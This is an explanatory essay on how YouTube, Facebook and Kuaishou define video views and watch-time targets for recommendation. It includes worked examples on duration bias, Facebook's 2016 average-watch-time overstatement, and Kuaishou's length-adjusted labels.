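Covington and Adams's ranking target is usually a simple function of expected watch time per impression, and YouTube keeps tuning it with A/B tests, according to a passage quoted by Tubefilter (2017). The weights in the training data cover only the clicked video, whereas YouTube's 2012 advice to creators concerned the whole viewing session. On its own, a target of seconds per impression gives long videos an advantage. If 2% of users click on a ten-minute video and watch 40% of it, the video averages 4.8 seconds per impression. A one-minute video that everyone who clicks watches to the end would need an 8% click-through rate to match it.

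Outside observations of YouTube's recommendations are consistent with this advantage. In 2018 the Pew Research Center followed 174,117 chains of recommendations, each starting from a random video on a popular English-language channel and continuing through four suggested videos. The suggested videos got progressively longer, Tubefilter (2018) reported. The study did not compare them with recommendations from before 2012, and popular long videos might also have risen under another target.

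YouTube also came to doubt that all watch time was valuable. By 2019, it had introduced two new internal measures of success in two years. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that one was "quality watch time", although the company was still deciding what counted as quality.

Goodrow's 2021 account describes a measure called valued watch time. YouTube asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. For those videos, the measure grows with every second watched, but a video rated three stars adds nothing, however long the user watched it.

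This second cut-off, at four stars, can also favour a video that some people love over one that everyone finds acceptable. Suppose viewers watch two videos for five minutes each. Everyone rates the first video three stars, while half rate the second five stars and the other half rate it one. Both videos average three stars, but the first gets no valued watch time and the second gets 2.5 minutes per viewing. If YouTube also counted three-star ratings, the first would get five minutes per viewing and the second still 2.5.

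Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would give. YouTube keeps some real answers out of training and checks the predictions against them. Because these answers come only from people who respond to surveys, the check cannot establish that the predictions are right for people who don't. Goodrow does not explain how the predicted ratings enter the ranking score. YouTube could count only viewings with a predicted rating of at least four stars. Or it could multiply watch time by the probability of such a rating, which would make the cut-off's effect more gradual.

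Valued watch time still grows with length, since ten minutes rated four stars count ten times as much as one minute with the same rating. For Shorts, YouTube has worked on separating enjoyment from length. Goodrow also points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes such videos whatever their ratings.

### Clickbait when creators can respond

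The example with the two thumbnails takes the videos as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what creators make when a platform ranks by engagement. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming tricks, g, which raise engagement but make the content worse for the user. On YouTube, g could stand for a sensational title or thumbnail. The simplest version of the model has three formulas:

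- The user's benefit is q − g/t + α, where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit from content made with no effort.
- Engagement is q + g.
- The creator's cost is q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks are the cheaper way to gain engagement.

The platform recommends the most engaging item among those whose benefit to the user is not negative. That item's creator earns 1, and every creator pays the cost of making their own item. Immorlica and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy.

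Quality and tricks rise together because a creator who adds only tricks eventually loses the user. With t = 1 and α = 0, the user accepts at most one unit of tricks for each unit of quality. A creator who wants more engagement uses as many tricks as the quality allows, then has to add quality before adding more tricks. So the videos with the most tricks also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for users who all have the same tolerance. When tolerance varies, the pattern holds among videos aimed at the same type of user, but not necessarily across all videos.

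The same example shows how quality can fall when tricks take more effort. Each unit of quality comes with one unit of tricks, so together they take 1 + γ units of effort. If tricks take no effort, a creator who puts in 0.6 units makes content with a quality of 0.6. If γ is 0.5, the same effort produces a quality of only 0.4, because the rest goes into tricks.

With two creators, each one's equilibrium spending is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the one who spends more wins. The winner spends two-thirds on average, so the average quality users consume is (2/3)/(1 + γ). It falls from 0.67 when tricks are free (γ = 0) to 0.44 when γ is 0.5, and approaches 0.33 as γ approaches 1. Immorlica and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms publish their ranking formulas, because creators would then spend less effort working out how to game them and could put more into quality.

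The recommendation depends heavily on the assumption that tricks take less effort than quality. If γ rises above 1 in the example, creators stop using tricks and average quality returns to 0.67. Making clickbait slightly harder could therefore lower quality, while making it hard enough that creators abandon it could raise quality. The result also assumes that users have the same tolerance for tricks and can judge both tricks and quality without error. The assumption of error-free judgment is a poor fit for a misleading thumbnail, which works because the viewer cannot tell what the video contains. In the paper's YouTube example, a negative benefit is instead interpreted as the point at which a user leaves the platform.

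Recommending by engagement can also leave users worse off than recommending at random. If α is 1 and everyone has the same tolerance, creators competing for engagement add tricks until the user's benefit is zero. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to make any effort, and the user keeps the benefit of 1. With two types of user, either system can be better for users.

The evidence for the link between tricks and quality is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users assessed tweets from their feeds. They measured tricks by how angry each tweet's author seemed, and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation was 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was close to zero. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets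 attract more of them.

YouTube has some evidence that sensational content can reduce watch time. According to Goodrow, when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no limits. But the model also allows for tricks that increase watch time, such as content that keeps people watching after they have stopped enjoying it, so replacing clicks with watch time changes which tricks are rewarded but doesn't remove the incentive to use them.

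The model covers engagement metrics in general and does not address cut-offs. It assumes that engagement rises smoothly as a creator adds quality or tricks, but a binary label for a single viewing changes only at the cut-off. The share of viewers who pass a cut-off could rise smoothly, but the model does not show where a platform should put that cut-off.

### Counting a view from the first frame

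On 24 August 2026 YouTube moved the cut-off of its public view counter to the first frame of playback for all formats. It had applied this rule to Shorts since 31 March 2025. The old measure continues under the name "engaged views". YouTube's *What are 'Engaged' Views on YouTube?* (2026) gives the rules for several cases:

| What happens | View | Engaged view |
|---|---|---|
| A user sees a thumbnail and does nothing | No | No |
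| A video plays automatically and the user moves on at once | Yes | No |
| A video plays automatically and the user stays past the first seconds | Yes | Yes |
| A user clicks or taps, and the video starts | Yes | Yes |

The change therefore affects automatic plays, such as those that start when someone rests a cursor on a thumbnail. If a long video starts automatically 10,000 times and 3,000 people stay past the first seconds, the counter now adds 10,000 views instead of 3,000, although nobody has watched for longer. YouTube still counts clicks and taps as before. Someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves after two seconds can add both a view and an engaged view, so neither count would help identify that kind of clickbait.

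YouTube has not said how many seconds an automatic play must last to count as an engaged view. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, said only "some amount of seconds", as quoted in Digiday's *The winners and losers of YouTube’s view count and monetization overhaul* (2026). YouTube has given a cut-off for paid skippable adverts, but it does not apply to ordinary videos. According to *How engagement metrics are counted*, an advert view becomes billable when the viewer finishes an advert lasting 11 to 30 seconds, watches 30 seconds of a longer one, or interacts with the advert before then.

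YouTube gave conflicting explanations about long videos. In its announcement of 17 August, it promised to keep the old measure in its analytics so that creators could see how many people chose to keep watching. On its help page, however, it restricted engaged views to Shorts and treated them as identical to views for long videos and live streams, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out. If the help page were right, engaged views of long videos would also count from the first frame, and the old measure would remain only for Shorts.

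The difference matters because YouTube calculates average view duration from engaged views. Suppose a long video starts automatically 1,000 times, 200 people leave after one second, and the other 800 watch for 240 seconds. The average remains 240 seconds under the announcement but falls to about 192 seconds under the help page. Two days after the announcement, YouTube defined engaged views for all formats and said it had not changed how it calculates average view duration or retention. This supports the announcement, and PPC Land had already suggested that the help page might be out of date.

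YouTube also says that it did not change its recommendations. Its help page for creators lists three groups of recommendation signals, which cover whether people choose to watch a video, keep watching it and enjoy it. The public view count is not one of these groups. The new rule could still affect recommendations indirectly if people are more likely to click on videos with high view counts, because the recommender would learn from the extra clicks.

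Anyone who uses public view counts to study YouTube now has to treat 24 August 2026 as a break in the data. Watch time divided by public views will fall for videos with many automatic plays, even if people watch as before. PPC Land found no mention of a plan to recalculate older counts.

### The partner programme in 2027

YouTube did not change its payment rules when it changed how it counted views, but in the same month it separately announced that it would double two of the thresholds for joining its Partner Program, which gives creators a share of advertising revenue. From 1 February 2027, a new channel will need 1,000 subscribers, as before, and either 8,000 qualified watch hours in 365 days or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days.

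YouTube's *What are qualified watch hours and Shorts views* (2026) limits qualified hours for long videos to time spent watching public videos and archived live streams, excluding views of a video shown as an advert. For Shorts, only engaged views of public videos qualify, and repeated loops do not count. The extra views gained by counting from the first frame therefore bring a channel no closer to either threshold.

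On the watch-hours route, a channel needs 120,000 viewings to reach 8,000 hours if people watch for four minutes on average, and 960,000 if they watch for 30 seconds. Every extra minute watched counts, whichever video it comes from, whereas the ten-minute advertising rule applied to the length of each video. On the Shorts route, a viewer who stays for 10 seconds counts as much as one who stays for a minute, as long as both pass the undisclosed cut-off. The channel needs to average about 222,000 such views a day for 90 days.

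Shorts creators already in the programme will also need 10 million views in every 90-day period to keep earning from Shorts, according to Digiday. A channel just below that cut-off will earn nothing from its Shorts for the period, however long people watched them. Jeff Bruno, an animator, called the requirement "insane" and said that creators of short videos were already considering longer ones. Joey Gagliardi, who directs creator programming at a talent agency, expected pressure to post more often, which could lower quality. Both spoke before the requirement took effect.

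## Facebook's three-second view and its correction for video length

Facebook began playing videos automatically in its News Feed in 2013. A video could then start because someone scrolled past it, so the number of starts no longer measured how many people had chosen to watch.

In 2014 Facebook set the cut-off for a view at three seconds, and videos that played automatically could count. Beck reports in *Facebook Upgrades Video Metrics To Track Duration Of Views & Audience Retention* that companies and publishers had previously seen only how many people started their videos. Soon afterwards, Simo (2014) announced in *The Latest on Facebook Video* that Facebook was starting to show view counts publicly and that its videos averaged more than a billion views a day.

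Matt Pakes, a Facebook product manager, defended the three-second rule in 2015, arguing that someone who stays for three seconds is not just scrolling and has shown an intention to watch, according to MarTech's *Facebook Defends Its 3-Second Video View Standard*. He was replying to Hank Green, a prominent YouTube creator, who objected that creators sell views to advertisers and that Facebook was using the word "view" for something worth far less. The Week's *Behind Facebook's dodgy video operation* reports Green's claim that almost 80% of Facebook's viewers had stopped watching after 30 seconds. Both men could be right, since a three-second cut-off can exclude people who scroll past but counts a brief look the same as a full viewing.

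Brandee's *3-second video views* reproduces Facebook's help text, which includes a rule for very short videos. If a video lasts less than three seconds, a view requires watching 97% of it, so a two-second video needs 1.94 seconds. Replayed seconds do not count.

### The first three seconds

Counting a view at three seconds favours videos whose opening makes people stop scrolling. Videos started without sound, so the opening also had to work silently. Entis (2016) reported that Levy, a Facebook employee, called this the "three-second audition" and advised small businesses to begin with striking footage. The technology site Recode, quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Now Favoring Videos With Higher Completion Rates* (2017), thought the three-second count and automatic playback had together led publishers to make videos that grab attention immediately.

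Suppose 1,000 people scroll to each of two cookery videos. The first opens with the cook introducing herself, and 400 people stay for at least three seconds, watching for 40 seconds on average. The second opens with a pan in flames, and 700 people stay for at least three seconds, but they watch for only 6 seconds on average. Facebook would count 400 views for the first video and 700 for the second, although these viewers watched the first for 16,000 seconds in total and the second for only 4,200.

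Facebook's ranking used more than this counter. From June 2014 it also considered whether someone had watched a video and for how long, along with likes, comments and shares (Welch and Zhang, *Showing Better Videos*, 2014). Welch and Zhang did not specify how long someone had to watch for a video to count as watched. In 2015 Facebook began to use more of people's actions on videos, because many people enjoy a video without liking, sharing or commenting on it (Facebook, *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, 2015). The video with the burning pan could therefore get more views and still rank lower.

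### The measurement error of 2016

In September 2016 Facebook apologised for overstating the average time that people spent watching videos. News reports explained that it had left out plays of less than three seconds, as Bailey (2016), in *Facebook apologizes to advertisers for counting error*, did. The formula in a later court filing, LLE One's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval and to Direct Notice of Settlement* (2019), is slightly different:

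reported average = total seconds played ÷ number of plays of three seconds or more.

Facebook's formula for average watch time left plays shorter than three seconds out of the count but kept their seconds in the total. If 60 of 100 plays last 1 second and the other 40 last 20 seconds, the total is 860 seconds and the true average is 8.6 seconds. The formula divides 860 by 40 and gives 21.5 seconds, although nobody watched for more than 20. Leaving out the short plays altogether would have given 20 seconds. This flaw may explain why some advertisers had complained of average watch times equal to the full length of their adverts.

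The size of the error depends only on the share of plays that reach three seconds. If 40% do, as in the example, the reported average is 2.5 times the true one (1/0.4), an overstatement of 150%. Facebook told Publicis Media, an ad-buying agency, that the overstatement was probably between 60% and 80%, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Facebook and left censoring* (Peng, 2016). Peng, a statistician, asked what this implied about actual viewing times. The range implies what share of plays reached three seconds, but it isn't enough to work out the true average.

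The advertisers who sued Facebook claimed a much larger overstatement, of 150% to 900%. They also cited two cases from an internal Facebook summary, which Nieman Lab's *Did Facebook’s faulty data push news publishers to make terrible decisions* (2018) reproduces. The table's last column follows from the formula.

| Source of the figure | Overstatement | Plays that reached three seconds |
|---|---|---|
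| Facebook's estimate | 60–80% | 56–63% |
| Advertisers' claim | 150–900% | 10–40% |
| Internal case: 2.0 seconds reported as 17.5 | 775% | 11% |
| Internal case: 2.4 seconds reported as 17.3 | 621% | 14% |

The two ranges could describe different sets of videos. People may scroll past most adverts but watch more of the videos from friends and favourite publishers for at least three seconds.

The error could also reverse the ranking of two videos, because it was larger for videos that a larger share of people skipped. If a second video had 20 plays of 1 second and 80 of 12 seconds, its true average would be 9.8 seconds, against 8.6 for the earlier example. Facebook would have reported 12.3 seconds for the second video and 21.5 for the first, so an advertiser who relied on the metric would have chosen the one with the lower true average.

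The advertisers alleged that Facebook knew of the problem long before it acted. Fortune (2018) reported that, after reviewing about 80,000 pages of internal records, they dated its knowledge to January 2015. That date is hard to reconcile with their own later filing, in which they said the faulty calculation began in February 2015. Facebook denied hiding the error and argued that it had not overcharged anyone, since it did not set prices by this metric. The advertisers replied that they had bought more advertising because of the inflated figures.

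Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle the suit, which it still called "without merit", according to Fortune (2019). The judge approved the settlement in June 2020. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order and Judgment Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020) covers more than a million advertisers and awards their lawyers $12 million in fees. After fees and legal costs, advertisers get at most about $27 each on average. Because the parties settled, no court decided how large the overstatement was or when Facebook learned of it.

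### Publishers' move to video

Several news publishers laid off writers and put more money into video in 2016 and 2017. Nieman Lab argued that Facebook's data and its executives' enthusiasm had contributed to this shift. In June 2016, for example, Nicola Mendelsohn, who ran Facebook's business in Europe, said text was declining and predicted that the feed would probably become all video. Publishers may have trusted such statements over their own figures.

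The timing does not fit a simple version of this argument. Of the seven publishers whose announcements Nieman Lab quotes, only Mashable made its cuts before Facebook disclosed that the averages were wrong. The other six, including Vice, MTV News and Fox Sports, announced theirs between February and August 2017, at least five months after the disclosure, though some may have planned them earlier.

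The error inflated the reported average watch time but not the number of counted views, which had reached 4 billion a day by 2015. That number could grow quickly just because more videos autoplayed and more people paused on them for three seconds. If Facebook's figures misled publishers about demand for video, the low cut-off may have misled them more than the faulty average did.

Outside research gave publishers reasons for doubt. The Reuters Institute studied 30 news outlets in 2016 and found that users spent about 2.5% of their visiting time on pages with video, although these made up 6.5% of all pages. The analytics company Parse.ly found that video posts received 30% less engaged time than the average post on its network of 700 sites. Both studies covered publishers' own sites, so an executive could accept the findings and still believe that people behaved differently on Facebook.

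Publishers had financial reasons to choose video as well:

- Video adverts earned higher rates than text or photo adverts, as Fortune (2016) noted.
- Facebook paid publishers a total of $50 million to make live video and favoured live videos of at least 10 minutes in its ranking, according to Axios (2017).
- In 2017 it planned to pay $10,000 to $35,000 for videos of five to ten minutes and up to $250,000 for videos of 20 to 30 minutes, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2017).

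These payments would have encouraged a move to video even if every average had been correct. Nieman Lab concedes it cannot separate the effect of Facebook's claims from many publishers' existing financial trouble. The inflated averages may have strengthened the case for video inside some companies, but they were probably not the main cause of the 2017 cuts.

### More weight for long videos

In January 2017 Facebook changed how its ranking treated video length. One of its signals was "percent completion", the share of a video that someone watched, not the share of plays that reached the end. Bapna and Park (2017) explained in *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates* that finishing a long video takes more commitment than finishing a short one, so Facebook would give this signal more weight as length increased. They expected long videos that people spent time watching to gain slightly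 and some short ones to lose slightly. The change did not apply to adverts.

Facebook did not publish the weights, so this example uses an invented one, the square root of a video's length in minutes. It applies that weight to the three videos from the first section, which viewers all leave at the same rate.

| Length of video | Average share watched | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 79% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
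| 60 seconds | 43% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 300 seconds | 10% | 2.24 | 0.22 |

The shortest video ranks first without weights, but the weights move the 60-second video ahead of it and leave the 300-second video last. If the weight rose in proportion to length, the score would rank videos by watch time, because the share watched multiplied by the length gives the seconds watched. The 300-second video would then rank first. Facebook's change therefore moved this signal partway from share watched towards watch time.

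Changing a cut-off works differently, because it changes which plays count as successes. Suppose a platform counts a play as a success when at least half the video is watched, then lowers the cut-off to one-fifth for 300-second videos. A play that ends after 70 seconds now counts as a success instead of a failure. The success rate in the example rises from 0.7% to 14%, but nothing after the first minute affects the label. Facebook's approach leaves the same play at 23% watched and gives that percentage more weight. A viewer who stays for 140 seconds still contributes twice as much as one who stays for 70, so the creator has a reason to improve the whole video.

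The weights also limit how much a creator can gain by padding a video. With the square-root weight, doubling a video's length raises its score only if average watch time increases by more than 41%. This fits Bapna and Park's warning that long videos people don't want to watch would not do better. Only Facebook knew how steep its own weight was, and with a steeper weight, a smaller increase in watch time would be enough to raise the score.

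A label that requires viewers to finish a video is also sensitive to errors in the video's recorded length. A small error can turn a finished play into an unfinished one, though it would barely change the average share watched. Facebook had disclosed an error of this kind two months earlier, after an outside company, Moat, found that it was undercounting the plays that reached 100% of a video. Facebook said in *An Update on Metrics and Reporting* (2016) that correcting how it read the video's length could raise the count by about 35%.

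Facebook presented the change as a way to stop penalising long videos. Peter Kafka of Recode, quoted by Nieman Lab (2017), saw it as part of a wider move towards watch time, meant to take advertising money from television. The two motives are compatible, since long videos also leave more room for adverts.

### Incentives at one and three minutes

A year later, Facebook tied payment more directly to length. Publishers in its advertising programme could previously put an ad break 20 seconds into a video of at least 90 seconds. From January 2018, videos had to be at least three minutes long, and the first break could come no earlier than one minute in, Digiday reported. Facebook gave viewer satisfaction as its reason, according to Tubefilter.

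This rule set both a minimum video length for payment and a minimum viewing time. A video of two minutes and 50 seconds could not carry an ad break, so making it ten seconds longer could allow it to earn advertising income. Viewers also had to keep watching until the advert. In the example where viewers leave at a constant rate, 51% reach 20 seconds but only 14% reach one minute. One publishing executive told Digiday that companies relying on the feed would "get squeezed" and would need more income from sponsors and product placement.

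Facebook brought similar numbers into its ranking in May 2019. In *Updates to Video Ranking* (2019), it stressed that holding viewers for at least one minute was important and promised more weight for videos that kept people engaged, especially those of three minutes or longer. A creator who extended a video past three minutes could now hope for both advertising income and wider distribution if viewers stayed.

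The evidence that creators stretched their videos in response is anecdotal. A passage quoted by Willison (2022) describes Facebook's video section as dominated by magicians and stage performers who kept people watching surreal, low-value videos long enough to trigger an advert. This fits the incentive, but does not show how common such videos were or how long they would have been under another rule. The evidence would be much stronger if it showed a sudden increase after January 2018 in videos lasting just over three minutes, with no similar increase among videos that could not carry adverts.

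By 2025, one of the watch-time predictions in Facebook's recommender used a cut-off of 30 seconds. Watching a video for 10 seconds counts as a three-second view but falls short of that cut-off.

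## Kuaishou's separate cut-offs for videos of each length

Researchers at Kuaishou have tried to remove duration bias by calculating a separate cut-off for videos of each length.

Quan and colleagues found that viewing time rises so steadily with video length that a model trained on watch time may learn little beyond the effect of length. *DVR* compared seven such models with a rule that recommends the longest videos to everyone. On WeChat Channels data, the best model achieved only 1.6% more watch time than this rule. The paper also split uploaders into halves by the average length of their videos, and the half with longer videos received more than 80% of the recommendations.

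### Effective views and long views

Quan and colleagues found that videos of similar length have similar completion rates, which is a reason to use length-relative labels. On Kuaishou, completion rates were fairly flat within each of five length bands, with boundaries at about 8, 18, 30 and 40 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues build two length-relative labels, both yes-or-no:

1. They sort all plays into groups by the length of the video.
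2. Within each group, they arrange the plays from the shortest watch time to the longest.
3. They find the median, which half of the plays reach, and the 75th percentile, which a quarter reach.
4. A play is an "effective view" if its watch time is at least the median for its group, and a "long view" if it is at least the 75th percentile.

Suppose these two values are 9 and 16 seconds for 20-second videos, and 35 and 80 seconds for two-minute videos. Watching for 12 seconds then counts as an effective view of a 20-second video but not of a two-minute one. Watching a two-minute video for 40 seconds also counts as an effective view, although it wouldn't under a rule that required watching half the video.

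About half of the plays in every group become effective views, so no length has an advantage over another. The label also doesn't show whether people prefer one length. If they enjoyed two-minute videos more than 20-second ones, both groups would still have the same share of effective views. Creators compete only with others in their group. If every two-minute video held its viewers for ten seconds longer, the cut-off would rise by ten seconds and no more plays would become effective views.

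Grouping videos by length doesn't account for other differences between videos or between users. Viewers may almost always leave an unpopular video before the median for its length, and a user who swipes quickly may rarely reach any median. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate three versions of each label. The first compares a play with plays of videos of similar length, the second with plays of videos that have the same recorded features, and the third with plays by users who share the viewer's features.

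The video-adjusted version loses some information about quality. If the features were detailed enough to identify a single video, half of that video's plays would count as successes however bad it was. The label could then show only who liked the video more than other people did.

### Percentile ranks and D2Q

Zhang and colleagues combine these labels with a finer one, the watch-time percentile rank, which is the share of plays in the same length group whose watch time is equal or shorter. A play that lasts at least as long as 83% of the plays in its group gets 0.83. The maximum is 1, even for an hour-long play.

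If every step in the ranking held the same number of plays, many of the label's values would mark trivial differences in watch time. With 300 such steps on Kuaishou, 41 label values covered watch times of 0 to 3 seconds, as many as covered 40 to 90 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more plays into each of the lower steps. For example, if four steps held 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the plays, their labels would be 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the model would not have to distinguish among the shortest 40% of plays.

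A play counts as a length-adjusted effective view if it falls in the upper half of these ranks. This label adds almost no information to the rank, but it gives the model a separate task of predicting which half a play falls in.

D2Q, which Kuaishou's researchers had introduced a year earlier in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, also uses ranks within length groups. It trains one model to predict the rank of a play, then looks up the watch time at that rank in the video's group. A predicted rank of 0.6 might correspond to 12 seconds for a 20-second video and 45 seconds for a two-minute one, so the longer video would come first. The researchers intended this, because they regard longer viewing of longer videos as a natural effect and want to remove only the extra exposure that long videos get from a biased model. D2Q can therefore predict watch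 time more accurately and still favour longer videos.

Dividing the videos into more, narrower groups makes comparisons fairer but leaves fewer plays in each group. With 1.2 billion plays for training, D2Q's average error fell from 36.5 seconds with a single group to 26.5 with 30 groups, then rose to 26.8 with 100.

Wide groups also leave some duration bias within each group. If viewers watch 40% of every video in a group that runs from 60 to 120 seconds, a 119-second video averages 48 seconds of watch time and a 61-second video averages 24. The longer video would rank well above the shorter one only because of its length. A creator who knew the boundaries would do best to make each video slightly shorter than its group's upper limit.

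Kuaishou tested D2Q on live users for 24 hours, with more than 15 million people in each group. D2Q raised total watch time by 0.746% over a model that predicts seconds directly, without a significant change in likes, follows, shares or comments. A third group received recommendations from an adaptation of YouTube's weighted logistic regression, which used a single cut-off for videos of all lengths, at the 60th percentile of watch time. This method raised watch time by only 0.184% but likes by 1.0%, which is outside the paper's range for chance variation in likes of about ±0.5%.

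### Two cut-offs on live users

Zhang and colleagues drew their data from Kuaishou's daily log, which covers about 346 million users, 45 million videos and 46 billion plays. They trained each model on 23 hours of plays and tested it on the following hour. They compared their labels with D2Q, ordinary regression on seconds, weighted logistic regression, and ordinal regression, which is designed mainly to put watch times in the right order. All the models ran in a system that also predicted clicks and complete plays, so even the simplest baseline was used alongside some yes-or-no targets.

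| Method | Ordering of plays (AUC) | Ordering within each user's plays | Average error in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.6597 | 0.6397 | 24.2 |
| Weighted logistic regression | 0.6711 | 0.6551 | 23.6 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.6727 | 0.6474 | 22.9 |
| D2Q | 0.6732 | 0.6581 | 22.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' labels | 0.6763 | 0.6617 | 21.8 |

The new labels did best on every measure, but their average error was only 4% below D2Q's. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Predictions became worse when they stopped grouping plays by length, and when they replaced the rank with the share of the video watched. Removing the length-adjusted version of the effective-view label hurt predictions more than removing either of the other two versions.

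They then ran a five-day A/B test in the app's Featured and Slide tabs. The table gives changes relative to the control group, which used weighted logistic regression, and "app use" means how often people opened the app and engaged with it.

| Version | Featured: watch time | Featured: app use | Slide: watch time | Slide: app use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Q | +0.27% | +0.11% | +0.36% | +0.14% |
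| Rank without length groups | +0.69% | +0.21% | +0.65% | +0.23% |
| Rank within length groups | +1.05% | +0.33% | +1.08% | +0.41% |
| The same, plus effective-view labels | +2.23% | +0.77% | +2.06% | +0.71% |
| The same, plus long-view labels | +1.55% | +0.57% | +1.28% | +0.56% |

The last two rows differ only in the cut-off, which is the median for effective views and the 75th percentile for long views. Adding effective-view labels to the length-adjusted rank raised the watch-time gain by 1.18 percentage points on the Featured tab and 0.98 on the Slide tab. Adding long-view labels instead raised it by 0.50 and 0.20. Yes-or-no labels can therefore improve a system that already has a finer measure, and the lower cut-off improved it more in this test.

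The test does not isolate the effect of any one label, because each of these rows adds the length-adjusted, video-adjusted and user-adjusted versions at once. Kuaishou's system also makes a separate ranking list from each prediction, so extra labels give it more lists to recommend from. No tested setup used the yes-or-no labels without the rank, or used both cut-offs at once.

Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error either. In D2Q's one-day test, watch time varied by about ±0.15% by chance. If the groups in the later test were about as large as D2Q's, the 0.68-point gap between the two cut-offs on the Featured tab is probably too large to be due to chance.

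Zhang and colleagues judged success by watch time and app use, and reported no survey answers, likes or shares from the live test. People may have watched more because the app recommended videos that suited them better, or videos that were harder to leave. The paper also does not report the lengths of the recommended videos, which would have helped show whether the extra viewing came from better matches or from a change in the mix of lengths.

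### Watch-time gain

*DVR* does report what happens to lengths when the target changes. Its measure, watch-time gain, uses the distance from the average instead of a rank:

watch-time gain = (watch time − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Each group contains videos of the same length to the nearest second, and the standard deviation measures how widely watch times in the group vary. If 60-second videos have a mean watch time of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of 20 seconds, a 45-second play has a gain of 1 and a 5-second play has a gain of −1.

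The researchers trained two models on WeChat Channels data, once with watch time as the target and once with watch-time gain. With watch time as the target, 60-second videos, the longest in the data, made up 52% of one model's recommendations and 56% of the other's. With watch-time gain, those shares fell to 18% and 19%, while the share of videos shorter than 20 seconds rose from less than 1.5% to about 9%. These are offline results, and the researchers left live tests to later work.

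Length can still affect predictions through related features, such as a video's category. The full *DVR* method therefore adds a second model that estimates a video's length from its predicted gain, and trains the first model to make that estimate inaccurate. In a test on WeChat data with one standard model, users left about 7% fewer recommended videos within two seconds with the full method than with the watch-time target.

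Longer videos can reach higher gains than short ones, even though the average gain in every group is zero. In the three-video example, where viewers leave every video at the same rate, a complete play has a gain of 0.67 for the 15-second video, 1.7 for the 60-second video and 9.0 for the 300-second video. Since a recommender picks from the top of its list, a long video that suits a user very well can beat any short one.

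### Short videos that most people finish

Percentile cut-offs can instead favour short videos. In the example, 61% of viewers finish the 15-second video, so its median and 75th-percentile watch times are both the full 15 seconds.

| Length of video | Median | 75th percentile | Effective views | Long views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 61% | 61% |
| 60 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 50% | 25% |
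| 300 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 50% | 25% |

The short video gets long views more than twice as often as the others, although its viewers are just as ready to leave. A creator could exploit this by making videos that end before most people would swipe away.

A higher cut-off extends the problem to more videos. In the example, the problem distorts effective views in videos shorter than 21 seconds and long views in videos shorter than 42 seconds. This may be one reason the median did better in Kuaishou's A/B test, though Zhang and colleagues did not examine it.

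Replays reduce the problem in practice, because someone who watches a 15-second video twice records 30 seconds of watch time. Wen and colleagues, who traced duration bias to truncation, found that replays were more common in shorter videos on both Kuaishou and WeChat Channels. If more than a quarter of viewers replay a video, the 75th percentile of watch time exceeds the video's length, so watching it once in full no longer counts as a long view.

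The handling of ties also affects which plays count as long views. *PIT-SUN* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later method from Kuaishou, gives tied values the middle of the ranks they cover. Complete plays of the 15-second video cover the ranks from 0.39 to 1, so each would get 0.70. With cut-offs at ranks of 0.5 and 0.75, each would count as an effective view but not as a long one.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses data from Kuaishou's single-column feed in which "long view" has a simpler definition: a play that lasts more than about 18 seconds or reaches the end. In the three-video example, this rule gives success rates of 61%, 55% and 55%, which are much closer together than those under the 75th-percentile rule. The 15-second video can succeed because complete plays count. On the real app, where people stay longer with longer videos, the rule would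 probably still favour longer videos.

### Counterfactual watch time

Wen and colleagues argue that finishing a video should not count as equally strong evidence of interest at every length. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, users who finished a video were more likely to like or forward it if it was long. Finishing a short video is weaker evidence because mildly interested users also reach the end.

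To solve this, they estimate counterfactual watch time, the time a user would spend on a video if it were long enough. For someone who leaves a 60-second video after 15 seconds, this time is 15 seconds, but for someone who finishes a 15-second video, the log shows only that it was at least 15 seconds.

In the three-video example, we can estimate how long viewers would have stayed on average if the videos had not ended. When viewers leave at a constant rate, this average equals the total seconds watched divided by the number of people who leave before the end. Of 1,000 people who start the 15-second video, about 393 leave early, and all 1,000 together watch for about 11,800 seconds. Dividing 11,800 by 393 gives 30 seconds. For the 60-second video, 865 people leave early and the total is 25,940 seconds, which again gives 30. The videos get the same estimate, as they should when their viewers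 leave at the same rate.

Wen and colleagues use a model of why people stop watching. They assume that the total reward from watching for w seconds is ω log(w + 1), so each second adds less than the one before, while each second costs the viewer a constant amount c. The viewer stops when the next second would cost more than it is worth, at w = ω/c − 1. They also set ω = 1/(−log r), where r is the user's interest on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving for r gives

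r = exp(−1/(c(w + 1))).

If c is 0.05, for example, a counterfactual watch time of 15 seconds corresponds to an interest of 0.29, and one of 60 seconds to 0.72. If a user leaves a longer video after 15 seconds, training moves the predicted interest towards 0.29. If a user finishes a 15-second video, training raises a prediction below 0.29 but barely changes one well above it.

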